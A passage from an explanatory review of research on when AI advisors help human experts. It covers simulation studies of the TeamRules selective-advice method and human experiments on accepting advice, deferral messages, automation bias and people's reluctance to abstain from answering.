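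A developer could fix this by displaying each rule's precision on the training cases where it contradicted the physician, which is easy to calculate from the recorded diagnoses. The acceptance model would then need new trial data, since physicians would see lower numbers and probably reject more advice. Some of the value TeamRules adds in simulation may depend on the higher numbers displayed now.

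## What simulations of advised experts found

Every published test of TeamRules pairs it with simulated experts. For each case, a program draws the expert's first judgment, which is right with a chosen probability. If the advice contradicts that judgment, the program determines whether the expert accepts the advice. Researchers can therefore set how an expert accepts advice and compare several advisors on that same expert, which no hospital could do. But the results hold only for people who behave like the simulated experts.

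### Rational, neutral and irrational people

In the 2022 study, Wolczynski and colleagues used five datasets. Three describe people: loan applicants (from the credit-scoring company FICO), US census respondents, and employees who may leave their jobs (HR). The other two, Checkers and Gaussian, are artificial. In Checkers, points lie on a two-by-two checkerboard and rules can have only one condition, so no rule set alone can do better than guessing. Gaussian has 20 features that combine in a complicated way.

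On the loan, HR and Gaussian data, the simulated person is always right about cases where a simple statistical model has low confidence, and guesses at random where the model's confidence is above 75 percent. The researchers gave this person one of three temperaments. A rational person accepts all advice that contradicts them on cases where they guess, and rejects contradicting advice on all other cases. An irrational person does the opposite. A neutral person follows some other pattern. With loans, for example, they accept advice about applicants who have a risk score of at least 65 and at least 24 credit accounts in good standing. Wolczynski and colleagues think the neutral temperament may be the closest to real experts.

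The simulations compared TeamRules with Bayesian Rule Sets, which advised on every case, and with a version of HyRS that used the person's decisions in place of the black box's. HyRS can learn where the person makes mistakes, but it ignores both α and whether the person will accept the advice. In the main tests, TeamRules was given the person's exact acceptance behavior rather than an estimate.

The following table gives some of the results with α at zero, when total team loss is simply the share of wrong final decisions.

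| Data and temperament | Person alone | TeamRules | HyRS | Bayesian Rule Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, rational | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.128 |
| FICO, rational | 0.229 | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| FICO, neutral | 0.229 | 0.211 | 0.215 | 0.241 |
| FICO, irrational | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.412 |
| HR, rational | 0.373 | 0.101 | 0.083 | 0.144 |
| HR, neutral | 0.373 | 0.364 | 0.362 | 0.381 |
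| HR, irrational | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.409 | 0.435 |

Advice can't help the simulated irrational people, because they accept it only where they already make no mistakes. TeamRules matched the person working alone on all five datasets, while constant advice nearly doubled the errors on the loan dataset.

With simulated neutral people, TeamRules removed only about 10 percent of the person's errors on Checkers, 8 percent on loans, 2 percent on the HR data, and less than 1 percent on the Gaussian and census data. The large gains all came with simulated rational people, who are the least like real experts if Wolczynski and colleagues are right about temperaments.

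TeamRules also lost some comparisons. With rational people, Bayesian Rule Sets did better on the loan, Gaussian and census data. On the loan data, the difference was about 21 errors among 1,892 test applications. HyRS beat TeamRules on the HR data, 0.083 to 0.101, but the test set had only 78 employees, so the difference is between one and two errors.

Always advising works well for a rational person when disagreement has no cost. This person rejects all advice about the cases they handle perfectly, so bad advice there does no harm. On the other loan cases they guess at random, so any advice that is right more than half the time helps. Staying silent can therefore only prevent useful corrections. TeamRules has to learn from limited data when to stay silent, and it sometimes does so when advice would have helped.

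The Checkers result shows that always advising the rational person is best only if the advice is better than their own judgment wherever they accept it. The rational person knows where they are weak but doesn't judge the advice itself. In their weak region on Checkers, they are still right 80 percent of the time, far more often than the one-condition rules, but they accept all advice that contradicts them there. Constant advice therefore raised their loss from 0.093 to 0.128.

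### Errors and contradictions as α rises

Wolczynski and colleagues then raised α from 0, where a contradiction adds nothing to team loss, to 0.8, where it adds most of what an error does. TeamRules had the lowest total team loss in most settings and was close to the best alternative in the others. Its lead grew as α rose, partly because HyRS and Bayesian Rule Sets learn the same rules whatever the value of α.

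The researchers also plotted wrong decisions against the number of contradictions, which leaves α out of the score. With rational and neutral people, TeamRules left no more errors than HyRS for the same number of contradictions. With α at zero, it came close to the error rate of Bayesian Rule Sets while contradicting the person much less often. This comparison is stronger evidence for TeamRules than its lead in total team loss.

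To measure the effect of withholding advice, the researchers built a version of TeamRules that had to advise on every case. With a rational person and α at zero, it performed the same as the original. As α rose, it could not reduce how often it contradicted the person. With neutral and irrational people on the loan data, it also led to more wrong decisions than the original at low values of α, because its advice led people to abandon correct judgments.

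All these tests assumed perfect knowledge of how the person responds to advice. In a separate test on the loan data, with α at 0.3, the researchers trained the acceptance model on fewer and fewer simulated responses. TeamRules generally still beat HyRS with acceptance models that were 60 to 85 percent accurate, depending on the setting. It stayed ahead with less accurate models in settings where its lead with a perfect model was larger.

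It is hard to say whether real acceptance models would be accurate enough. Mozannar and colleagues reached 62 percent accuracy with Copilot's users, which would be enough in the easiest simulated setting but not in the hardest.

### Experts who state their confidence

For the 2024 study, Wolczynski and colleagues used heart disease, FICO and HR data, and varied the experts' behavior more. Some experts were right 60 percent of the time on cases that a simple model found easy and 100 percent of the time on the rest, which made up 25 to 30 percent of the data. Others were right 60 percent of the time about one group (patients under 50, loan applicants with fewer than 24 accounts in good standing, or employees over 32) and 95 percent of the time about everyone else.

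Each expert also had a confidence level that affected whether they accepted advice. Some experts' confidence was close to their true accuracy, while others' depended partly on the group. For example, on the heart disease cases that were easy for the simple model, the latter experts were 100 percent sure of their diagnoses for women and 20 percent sure for men. The 20 percent figure is strange for a yes-or-no question, since someone who is only 20 percent sure of "yes" should have answered "no."

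The program combines the expert's confidence with the confidence displayed beside the advice to give a probability that the advice is right. It then distorts this probability in the way people often do, overweighting small chances and underweighting large ones. If w is the distorted probability, the published settings reduce to

acceptance probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−15(w − 0.5)))

The expert accepts half of all contradictions when w is 0.5, about 18 percent when it is 0.4, and about 82 percent when it is 0.6. If the expert's confidence and the advice's displayed confidence combine as independent evidence, an expert who is 20 percent sure accepts about 99 percent of contradictions displayed with 70 percent confidence, while one who is 100 percent sure accepts almost none. An acceptance model can easily learn such sharp differences.

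The researchers compared TeamRules with the task-only advisor and with three reduced versions of itself:

- one assumed that the expert would accept every contradiction
- one treated contradictions as free during training
- one did both

All of the advisors found candidate rules with the same method and used the same kind of search, so the differences between them came mainly from what each one optimized and whether it could abstain.

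### Accurate advisors that reduce value

The 2024 study has eight main comparisons, with α between 0 and 0.5. In each, TeamRules added the most value or about as much as the best alternative, and it never left the team worse off than the expert alone. The task-only advisor caused the largest losses, even though it was more accurate than the expert in six of the eight.

In one of the heart disease comparisons, the expert was right 83 percent of the time and the task-only rules 78 percent. Advice from the task-only rules reduced value even when contradictions carried no penalty. TeamRules, which used the same kind of rules, added value at low α and avoided the losses at higher α.

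This is possible because the expert is much less accurate with some patients than their average suggests. If the expert correctly diagnoses 60 percent of patients under 50 and 95 percent of the others, an average of 83 percent means that about a third of the patients are under 50. Out of every 100 patients, the expert misdiagnoses about 14 younger ones and 3 older ones. A rule that correctly diagnoses 80 percent of the younger patients could help a great deal, even if the full rule set would do worse than the expert overall.

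As the break-even formula predicts, the version that assumed full acceptance matched TeamRules when contradictions carried no penalty, but fell behind as the penalty grew.

The researchers also took rules trained only for accuracy and applied the TeamRules value test to them. The full TeamRules method did clearly better than these filtered rules in some settings and about the same in others. So in some settings, a hospital could get much of the benefit by filtering the advice of an ordinary rule set, without training a new one for each physician.

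At values of α from 0.6 to 1, the other advisors lost much value. TeamRules avoided losses by mostly staying silent, and it made small gains in some settings at 0.6. Giving no advice at all would also have avoided every loss. Advisors have little choice but to stay silent at these values of α. At 0.6, advice that is right 90 percent of the time breaks even only if the expert accepts 75 percent of it, and at 1 no advice can add value.

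### An overconfident doctor

Two case studies examine TeamRules in more detail. In the first, the expert is Doctor A, who diagnoses heart disease correctly in 90 percent of men and 60 percent of women, and is 97.5 percent confident in the diagnoses for both. Wolczynski and colleagues based the difference in accuracy on evidence that physicians misdiagnose heart failure more often in women. They set α at 0.1.

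Of the diagnoses that TeamRules contradicted, 65 percent were of women. The doctor's overall accuracy of 87.5 percent implies that only about one patient in 12 was a woman, so TeamRules was roughly 20 times as likely to contradict a woman's diagnosis as a man's. It also improved a few diagnoses of men. The task-only advisor contradicted the doctor more often, gave less accurate and less confident advice, and reduced value overall.

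Doctor A's confidence makes most advice useless, however accurate it is. The following table uses the acceptance formula from the main experiments, again assuming the two confidences combine as independent evidence. Doctor B, from an additional case study, has the same skills as Doctor A but is only 60.5 percent confident about women.

| Confidence displayed with the advice | Doctor A accepts | Doctor B accepts, for women |
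|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 89% |
| 90% | 4% | 97% |
| 95% | 17% | 99% |
| 99% | 88% | almost 100% |

With α at 0.1, advice for Doctor A can break even only if its displayed confidence is about 94 percent or more. TeamRules therefore searched for unusually precise rules. Doctor A was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice about women as the task-only advisor's. The version that assumed the doctor would accept all advice was also accurate about women, but Doctor A rejected more of its advice.

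TeamRules gave Doctor B more advice about women and displayed lower confidence with it. TeamRules still added the most value, but every advisor added more for Doctor B than for Doctor A because Doctor B knew their own weaknesses.

The focus on women also left most errors unaddressed. By the same arithmetic, nearly three quarters of Doctor A's errors concerned men, because far more of the patients were men. Those errors are hard to correct. Doctor A diagnoses 90 percent of men correctly, so an advisor that contradicts those diagnoses will usually be wrong unless it can identify the few men who were misdiagnosed.

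In *Why We Need Personalized AI-Advisors for Biased Human Decision-Makers*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang describe similar results for a simulated person who predicts incomes less accurately for non-white people. TeamRules again helped most where the person was weakest. Although it had no fairness goal, this made the final decisions more equal between groups because the person's errors were concentrated in one of them.

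### When a miss costs three times as much

The second case study is the earlier example in which a miss carries three times the penalty of a false alarm and contradictions carry none. The expert correctly diagnoses 60 percent of younger patients with the disease and 95 percent of everyone else. The unequal penalties also make the expert 1.5 times as likely as usual to accept a warning of disease and half as likely to accept reassurance.

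TeamRules had an added value of 0.122 false alarms per patient in this example, despite 17.6 percent more errors. Wolczynski and colleagues found that the task-only advisor did far worse, with an added value of 0.002 and 41.4 percent more errors. Based on the published figures, TeamRules led to about 7 fewer misses and 9 more false alarms per 100 patients, compared with about 3 fewer misses and 8 more false alarms for the task-only advisor.

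The results differ greatly between patient groups. In this table, each group's added value is its share of the total, so the four values sum to the total, apart from rounding.

| Patients | Added value, TeamRules | Added value, task-only | Change in errors, TeamRules | Change in errors, task-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, with disease | 0.184 | 0.127 | −71% | −49% |
| Younger, without disease | −0.046 | −0.027 | +300% | +175% |
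| Older, with disease | 0.034 | −0.047 | −67% | +92% |
| Older, without disease | −0.048 | −0.052 | +668% | +721% |
| All patients | 0.122 | 0.002 | +17.6% | +41.4% |

Most of the benefit went to younger patients whose disease the expert often missed. TeamRules reversed 71 percent of those misses. The task-only advisor reversed fewer, and it also led the expert to dismiss real disease in older patients, the most serious kind of mistake.

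For older patients overall, TeamRules reduced value by 0.014, even with misses counted three times. It contradicted the expert on 60 percent of the healthy ones, and was almost always wrong when it did. The expert alone would have misdiagnosed about 5 percent of these healthy patients, compared with about 38 percent with advice. An advisor can therefore add value overall across a hospital's patients while making diagnoses worse for a large group of them.

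The likely cause is that the value test estimates the chance of disease without using the expert's diagnosis. The rates of advice in the study imply that about 70 percent of the older patients had heart disease. At these costs, a warning is worth giving when the chance of disease is above 25 percent, so a model that used only a patient's age would warn about everyone in the group. But this expert diagnoses 95 percent of older patients correctly. When the expert records "no heart disease," the average chance of disease falls to about 10 percent, and a warning is worthwhile only if the rest of the record contains strong evidence of disease. Adding the expert's diagnosis to the outcome model might prevent many of these false alarms.

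### When the acceptance model is wrong

In the main experiments of the 2024 study, when the acceptance model compared a contradiction the expert would accept with one they would reject, it gave the first a higher probability more than 90 percent of the time. Wolczynski and colleagues then paired an advisor already trained on the heart disease data with experts whose behavior departed increasingly from what the model predicted. The advisor's added value shrank, and in some cases with high α it fell below zero.

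Testing each advisor on separate validation cases, and discarding it if the expert did better alone, prevented these losses in the simulations. Often this safeguard made no difference, because the expert still did better with the advisor.

The safeguard may be less reliable when there are few validation cases. The heart disease data had 87 validation patients and the HR data had 38 employees. With 38 cases, one error changes the measured accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, which could be as large as the whole benefit of the advice. A hospital with so few cases could easily discard a useful advisor or keep a harmful one.

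### How far the results apply to real experts

No real person took part in any of these tests, and the simulated people suited the method in several ways. In the 2024 study, they responded to advice based on their own confidence and the displayed confidence, the same two inputs the TeamRules acceptance model uses. The case with unequal costs added the direction of the advice. A real physician may also react to a mistake the software made that morning, or to a full waiting room. Adding random noise to the simulated responses doesn't test the effect of such reactions, because a physician who is losing trust in the software changes systematically.

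The simulated experts also accepted or rejected each rule without considering its conditions, so a black box with the same recommendations and confidence levels would have produced the same results. The simulations therefore provide no evidence for one of the main reasons to use rules, which is that experts can check them. The results could be too pessimistic if real physicians reject bad rules after reading them, or too optimistic if they reject good rules that look odd.

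Several of the simulated experts were weak in areas where a model could help. In the 2022 study, they guessed at random on many of the cases where a simple model was confident and were perfect where it was unsure. Half of the skill patterns in the 2024 study followed a milder version of this. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which people and AI make different mistakes. But a real physician may well struggle with the same ambiguous patients as the model, which would leave an advisor fewer errors to correct.

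The choice of baselines makes it hard to say how TeamRules compares with other methods. The 2022 simulations compared it with two methods designed for other purposes. The 2024 simulations compared it with a task-only advisor and three versions of TeamRules with parts removed. Wolczynski and colleagues describe two of these as improved versions of earlier approaches, by Noti and Chen and by Bansal and colleagues, but they didn't run the original methods. Removing parts is a good way to find out what each one contributes, but it can't show whether a quite different design would do better.

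The data are another weakness. The heart disease test set has 127 patients, so an accuracy of 78 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Averaging over many repetitions evens out the simulated expert's random choices, but the whole dataset still has only 719 patients. The HR test set has 143 fictional employees, whose records were invented to resemble a real workplace, so the results are weak evidence about real decisions to stay or leave. The FICO data are a better test, with 1,080 test applications in 2024 and 1,892 in 2022.

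Wolczynski and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations "may not fully capture the complexity of human experts in practice." They argue that such a method must first be shown to be robust across many kinds of expert, task and cost, which only simulation can cover, and that trials with physicians are expensive and hard to arrange. Simulating first is reasonable, because a trial could test only a few advisors and it would be wrong to start with one that fails even when people behave as expected.

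A simulation can prove that an advisor more accurate than the expert can still make the team worse, because one consistent example is enough to show that this is possible. It can't predict how many errors TeamRules would prevent in a hospital, since that depends on how the hospital's physicians behave. Simulating many different experts also doesn't test an assumption built into all of them.

No trial of TeamRules with real people, and no independent replication, appears to have been published by early December 2026. Noti and Chen did test their own method of selective advice in a large experiment with human participants.

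## Experiments on accepting advice and on staying silent

Researchers programmed the simulated experts to accept advice according to a fixed tendency that a model could learn, and to decide exactly as they would have alone when they received no advice. Real people may not meet either of these assumptions.

### Predicting whether people accept advice

Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, asked 404 people online to each predict whether 40 loan applicants would default. For each applicant, participants saw seven facts about the loan and applicant, an AI model's recommendation and the model's confidence, and they accepted or rejected the recommendation. A correct decision earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 5 points for about half of the participants and 20 points for the others. Participants did not learn during the task which decisions were correct.

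The researchers then searched for the formula that best predicted these choices. The simplest formulas used only the AI's confidence, and all of them did worse than logistic regression. Formulas that also included the person's own judgment did as well as logistic regression. In the best formula, people combine their own confidence with the AI's to estimate whether the recommendation is right. They are then more likely to accept it if they agree with it and less likely if they disagree, especially when they are sure of their own judgment. This supports the TeamRules acceptance model, which uses the same two confidence levels.

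The support is limited because the best formula only matched logistic regression. Wang and colleagues also didn't record what participants thought before they saw the advice, but estimated it from 211 other people who had judged loans without AI. The formula therefore describes an average person, and the study can't show how well a model would predict a particular physician.

One version of the formula included a chance that people would repeat their previous choice out of general trust or distrust. That chance was estimated at zero, which suggests that participants judged each recommendation separately. But they never saw the AI make a mistake, so they had little reason to change how much they trusted it.

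Acceptance did depend on the stakes. In the fitted formula, a 70 percent chance that the recommendation is right counts as about 84 percent when the penalty for errors is small and 63 percent when it is large. Participants who faced the larger penalty also gave more weight to their own disagreement with the AI. This is a problem for TeamRules, which learns about acceptance from trial advice that affects no one's care, because physicians may reject more advice about real patients than they did in the trial.

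In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) later modeled AI assistance as a nudge that changes how people weigh information. Their model predicted people's behavior better than several baselines. People with different cognitive styles responded differently to the assistance, which is a reason to fit acceptance models to individuals rather than to an average person.

### Good advice that people underuse

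People also respond too little to the quality of an adviser. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were more accurate than the participant, and others were less accurate. Some were overconfident, and some stated confidence levels that poorly predicted whether they were right.

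Advice improved participants' decisions, but less than it could have. Participants consistently gave too much weight to their own judgment, even when the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were. The gap between their performance and the best possible performance was largest with the best advisers. The simulated experts in the 2024 TeamRules study, such as Doctor A, were far more responsive. If real physicians respond less to displayed confidence than these simulated experts do, more precise rules will gain less acceptance than the simulations suggest.

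One way to make up for this is to overstate the advisor's confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried it on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Participants placed a pointer on a scale between two answers, saw advice marked on the same scale and could then move the pointer.

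The researchers first collected almost 7,900 responses from 246 people and trained a small neural network to predict when someone would move the pointer. Given one case where a new participant moved it and one where they didn't, the network assigned a higher probability to the case with the move more than 81 percent of the time. This result is encouraging, but the task was easier than predicting whether a physician will reverse a diagnosis, because even a small change in confidence counted as a move, including when the person and the advice already agreed.

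They then used the predictions to choose how far to inflate the advisor's confidence, and tested the result on new participants. Final accuracy was higher than with uninflated confidence on nearly all the tasks. Among 100 participants in Britain, it rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The overall gain for American and British participants combined was statistically significant.

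The gain depended on the advice being more accurate than the people receiving it. The advice was right 78 to 90 percent of the time, while people alone were right 64 to 73 percent. Inflated confidence also makes wrong advice more convincing, so it would harm an expert who is usually right when they disagree with the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts, and they assumed that people don't adapt to the advisor over time. But physicians who noticed that advice shown with "95 percent" confidence was often wrong would probably start to discount it.

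### Selective advice in a large experiment

Noti and Chen tested selective advice on 1,096 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. The software could then show an algorithm's estimate, and the participant could revise their own. The cases came from real defendants whom courts had released, so the researchers knew the outcomes.

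The researchers used 6,250 earlier estimates by 250 people to teach the software when to give advice. They labeled a case as worth advising on if the algorithm's estimate was closer to the true outcome than the person's. They then trained a random forest to predict these labels from the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate.

Unlike TeamRules, this advising policy is the same for everyone, does not account for whether the person is likely to accept the advice, and does not penalize disagreement. It also uses the person's first judgment to predict who is right, which the TeamRules outcome model does not.

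Noti and Chen compared five groups. In the table, the average error is the average gap between the final estimate and the outcome. The outcome is 100 percent if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 percent otherwise. The quadratic score is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better.

| When the software gave advice | Average error, in points | Quadratic score | Advice followed exactly |
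|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.0 | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 42.2 | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random | 42.2 | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the learned policy recommended it | 37.8 | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when the algorithm was closer to the truth | 34.7 | 0.825 | 72.3% |
| Algorithm alone | 39.7 | 0.801 | – |

The learned policy gave advice in 37 percent of cases. It correctly chose whether to show advice 74 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for constant advice. People who received selective advice did significantly better on both measures than those who received constant advice. Advice at random times brought no such benefit, so the timing mattered. The group with perfect timing is only a benchmark, because the software used the true outcomes to decide when to advise.

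The average error makes the benefit look larger than it was. About 30 percent of the defendants in the algorithm's data violated their terms, so someone who wrote "0 percent" for everybody would have an average error of about 30 points, better than any group in the table. The quadratic score doesn't reward this, because honest probabilities give the best expected score. By that measure, selective advice beat constant advice by 0.011, while constant advice beat no advice by 0.051. People with selective advice still did slightly worse than the algorithm alone.

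Selective advice also changed the kind of errors people made. When the researchers counted every estimate above 30 percent as "high risk," they found that:

- people with selective advice gave this label to 23 percent of defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38 percent for people with constant advice
- people with selective advice failed to give it to 51 percent of defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42 percent

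The training method probably contributed to this. When the algorithm's estimate is lower than the person's, it is closer to the truth if the defendant keeps to the terms, as most do. Training therefore favored showing low estimates more often than high ones. Constant advice was the better choice in this experiment if a miss is more than three or four times as bad as a false alarm.

All advice except random advice also made errors more unequal by race. On a measure of how far errors favored white defendants over Black defendants, people without advice scored 0.094, people with selective advice 0.145 and people with constant advice 0.152. The algorithm alone scored worse than any of the groups.

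### Acceptance depends on how often advice appears

The last column of the table shows that people don't have a fixed tendency to accept advice. They followed 68 percent of the advice that appeared at random times but only 31 percent of the advice that appeared every time. Better advice can't explain the difference, because the software picked the random cases without regard to quality. Within the random group, people who saw less advice followed a larger share of it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect.

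The acceptance probability p in the break-even formula therefore depends partly on the advisor's behavior. If a hospital measures p with software that always gives advice, it may underestimate how often physicians would accept rarer advice. Selective advice can also influence people about as much with far fewer interruptions. People adopted the algorithm's exact estimate for at most 31 of every 100 defendants when they saw it every time, and for at most 27 of every 100 when the learned policy showed it for 37.

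In their personal finance experiment with 455 participants, Wolczynski and colleagues found this effect only in people who rated their own financial skill highly. The software withheld advice on two of eight decisions (25 percent), while Noti and Chen's learned policy withheld it in 63 percent of cases, which may explain why the results differ.

Wolczynski and colleagues also tracked acceptance over time among these self-rated experts, using only decisions where their first answer was wrong. Before the AI first abstained, they accepted 61 percent of its advice, close to the 57 percent in the group that always received advice. Afterward, acceptance was 67 percent with the abstaining AI and 41 percent in the group that always received advice. Abstaining therefore seems to have prevented a decline more than it raised acceptance. The comparison is based on only 182 decisions.

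The self-rated experts also found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. Their average rating of mental effort fell from 2.64 to 2.14 on a five-point scale, while other participants' average stayed at 2.81. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to this lower effort, but by their own estimate it accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points.

TeamRules applies its reconciliation cost α only when advice contradicts the person, and another result raises doubts about this choice. Self-rated experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later. If anything, acceptance declined more among those who had met less disagreement. Evaluating advice may be tiring even when it agrees with the person.

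The effect of abstention on people depended on how skilled they thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict it. A developer therefore can't use a physician's error rate to predict how that physician will react to an advisor that often gives no advice.

### Learned support and the person's own skill

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had participants choose exercise programs for fictional patients with help from software. The software could show a recommendation with an explanation, show an explanation alone, offer advice on request or withhold the answer.

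The researchers first had the software choose kinds of support at random for 142 people. They then used reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that lead to the highest total reward over a series of decisions, to work out which kind to give. The choice depended on how uncertain the AI was and how much the person enjoyed demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The researchers trained one version to increase correct decisions during the task and another to increase correct answers afterward, as a measure of what the person had learned.

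In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for accuracy led to significantly better decisions than the other kinds of support. According to AlphaGalileo's news release about the work, *AI Recommendations*, people with this support did better in many cases than people alone or the AI alone. The experiments show that adapting support to the person and the case can help, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from withholding answers.

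Improving people's skill was harder. People learned significantly more from the version trained for learning than from the version trained for accuracy, but only in the first experiment and only if they had a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues suggest the effect was limited because the signal in the data was weak and because none of the available kinds of support reliably helps people learn. They also found that people with a low need for cognition rarely asked for advice when it was available on request. Leaving the choice to the user would therefore give these people little help.

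Noti and Chen found some signs of learning too. With selective advice, 62 percent of people's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's, compared with 58 percent with constant advice and 52 percent with none. As people improved, the software gave less advice. But participants were mostly learning to match the algorithm, and they became only slightly better at predicting what defendants actually did.

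Constant advice also discouraged people from estimating a risk of zero. Without advice, people gave a zero in 10.5 percent of their estimates, and these estimates were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never gave a zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving zeros too. People with selective advice gave them 11 percent of the time. Constant advice can therefore weaken the independent judgment that makes a second opinion useful.

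### What people infer when a model defers

Most calculations of the benefit of withholding advice assume that people who receive none perform as they would without any AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which can be hard to see when far away or camouflaged.

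Every participant judged 80 photographs that a model was too uncertain to classify. The researchers varied whether participants were told that the model had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. They chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half. Two of the figures below are calculated from published averages and are approximate.

| Accuracy of participants | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
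|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people only that the model had deferred gave the best results. Bondi and colleagues think participants took the message to mean that the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder. The researchers didn't measure how long people looked, so this is a guess.

Showing people the uncertain prediction lowered their accuracy overall, even though the prediction was right as often as wrong. Without the deferral message, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. Photographs that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too. When the model was right, most people were already right without its help, so the prediction had fewer errors to correct. When the model was wrong, people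 were close to guessing and easier to mislead.

The message had a different effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians had to decide on a treatment for each condition.

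Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. For the other group, the software hid every wrong score, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the experiment tests how clinicians react to a nearly ideal selection. The results below cover only the conditions whose scores were selected for hiding.

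| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All scores, including wrong ones | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A deferral message instead | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the AI's wrong scores stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce missed treatments. When the AI was wrong about a patient who had a disease, its score suggested that the disease was unlikely. Clinicians who saw a deferral message instead missed these treatments as often as those who saw the wrong score, so many seem to have treated the message as if it also suggested that the disease was unlikely.

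This happened even though the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily and drew attention away from the others. The wildlife task had only one question per photograph, so no other score could draw attention away. Clinicians also rated cases slightly harder when the model deferred, so they may have recognized the message as a warning and still undertreated the condition it referred to.

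The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have affected the comparison with them. But tiredness would probably have increased both kinds of error, and the rate of unneeded treatments hardly changed.

### Silence after a first judgment

TeamRules instead withholds advice after the physician has recorded a diagnosis, so its silence can't directly influence that diagnosis. It can still affect how sure the physician feels and whether they order another test.

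If the software shows only contradictions, a physician can reasonably take silence as agreement. Suppose a physician correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients. The software correctly contradicts 15 of the 20 errors and wrongly contradicts 5 of the correct diagnoses. It shows nothing for the other 80 patients, and the physician is right about 75 of them, or 94 percent, compared with 80 percent of all patients.

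Now suppose the software withholds 10 of the 15 correct warnings because this physician would probably reject them. It is then silent about 90 patients, and the physician is right about 75 of them, or 83 percent. A physician who still takes silence as agreement will be too confident, including about the 10 patients for whom the software had detected the physician's error. Silence is more misleading for a more stubborn physician because the software withholds more correct warnings.

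A message could distinguish these cases, for example by stating that no rule covers the patient. The clinicians' experiment suggests that even a clear message needs testing, because people can confirm they understand it and still act as if it meant something else.

### Advice and the option of not deciding

The break-even formula gives a person two options, yes and no, but a physician can also decide that they don't know enough yet. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice affects this choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong.

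In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could ask the AI. In the second, which used prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The third also measured confidence and accuracy. Without money at stake, people without AI were correct 28 percent of the time and had an average confidence of 30 out of 100, while people with access to AI were correct 10 percent of the time and had an average confidence of 76.

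Financial incentives made people more careful. When a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, people in the third experiment consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, down from 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10 to 17 percent. As in the loan experiment, people relied on AI less when the stakes were higher. But people with AI still declined to answer only 2 percent of the questions, compared with 21 percent for people without it.

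In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1 percent of the questions with advice and 35 percent without it. With money at stake, they declined 7 percent with advice and 39 percent without it. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people having to ask for advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues' results show a harm from bad advice that the formula leaves out. A physician who would have ordered another test may settle for a wrong diagnosis instead. Withholding weak advice could preserve that caution, although none of these experiments tested an AI that withheld advice on purpose. Marcoccia and colleagues also used bad advice deliberately, so their results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

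### From volunteers to experts

Most of these participants were online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Their advisors were often more accurate than they were, so accepting more advice usually helped. An experienced physician may be more accurate than the software on many cases and has more reason to resist it. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. Acceptance rates measured on volunteers are therefore poor estimates of how often specialists would accept advice. The self-rated experts in the finance experiment are closer to specialists in attitude, but they were not finance professionals.

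The evidence that silence affects people generalizes better, because Jabbour and colleagues found the effect in practicing clinicians. Bondi and colleagues also tested two experts on the Serengeti photographs, and the deferral message helped both, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

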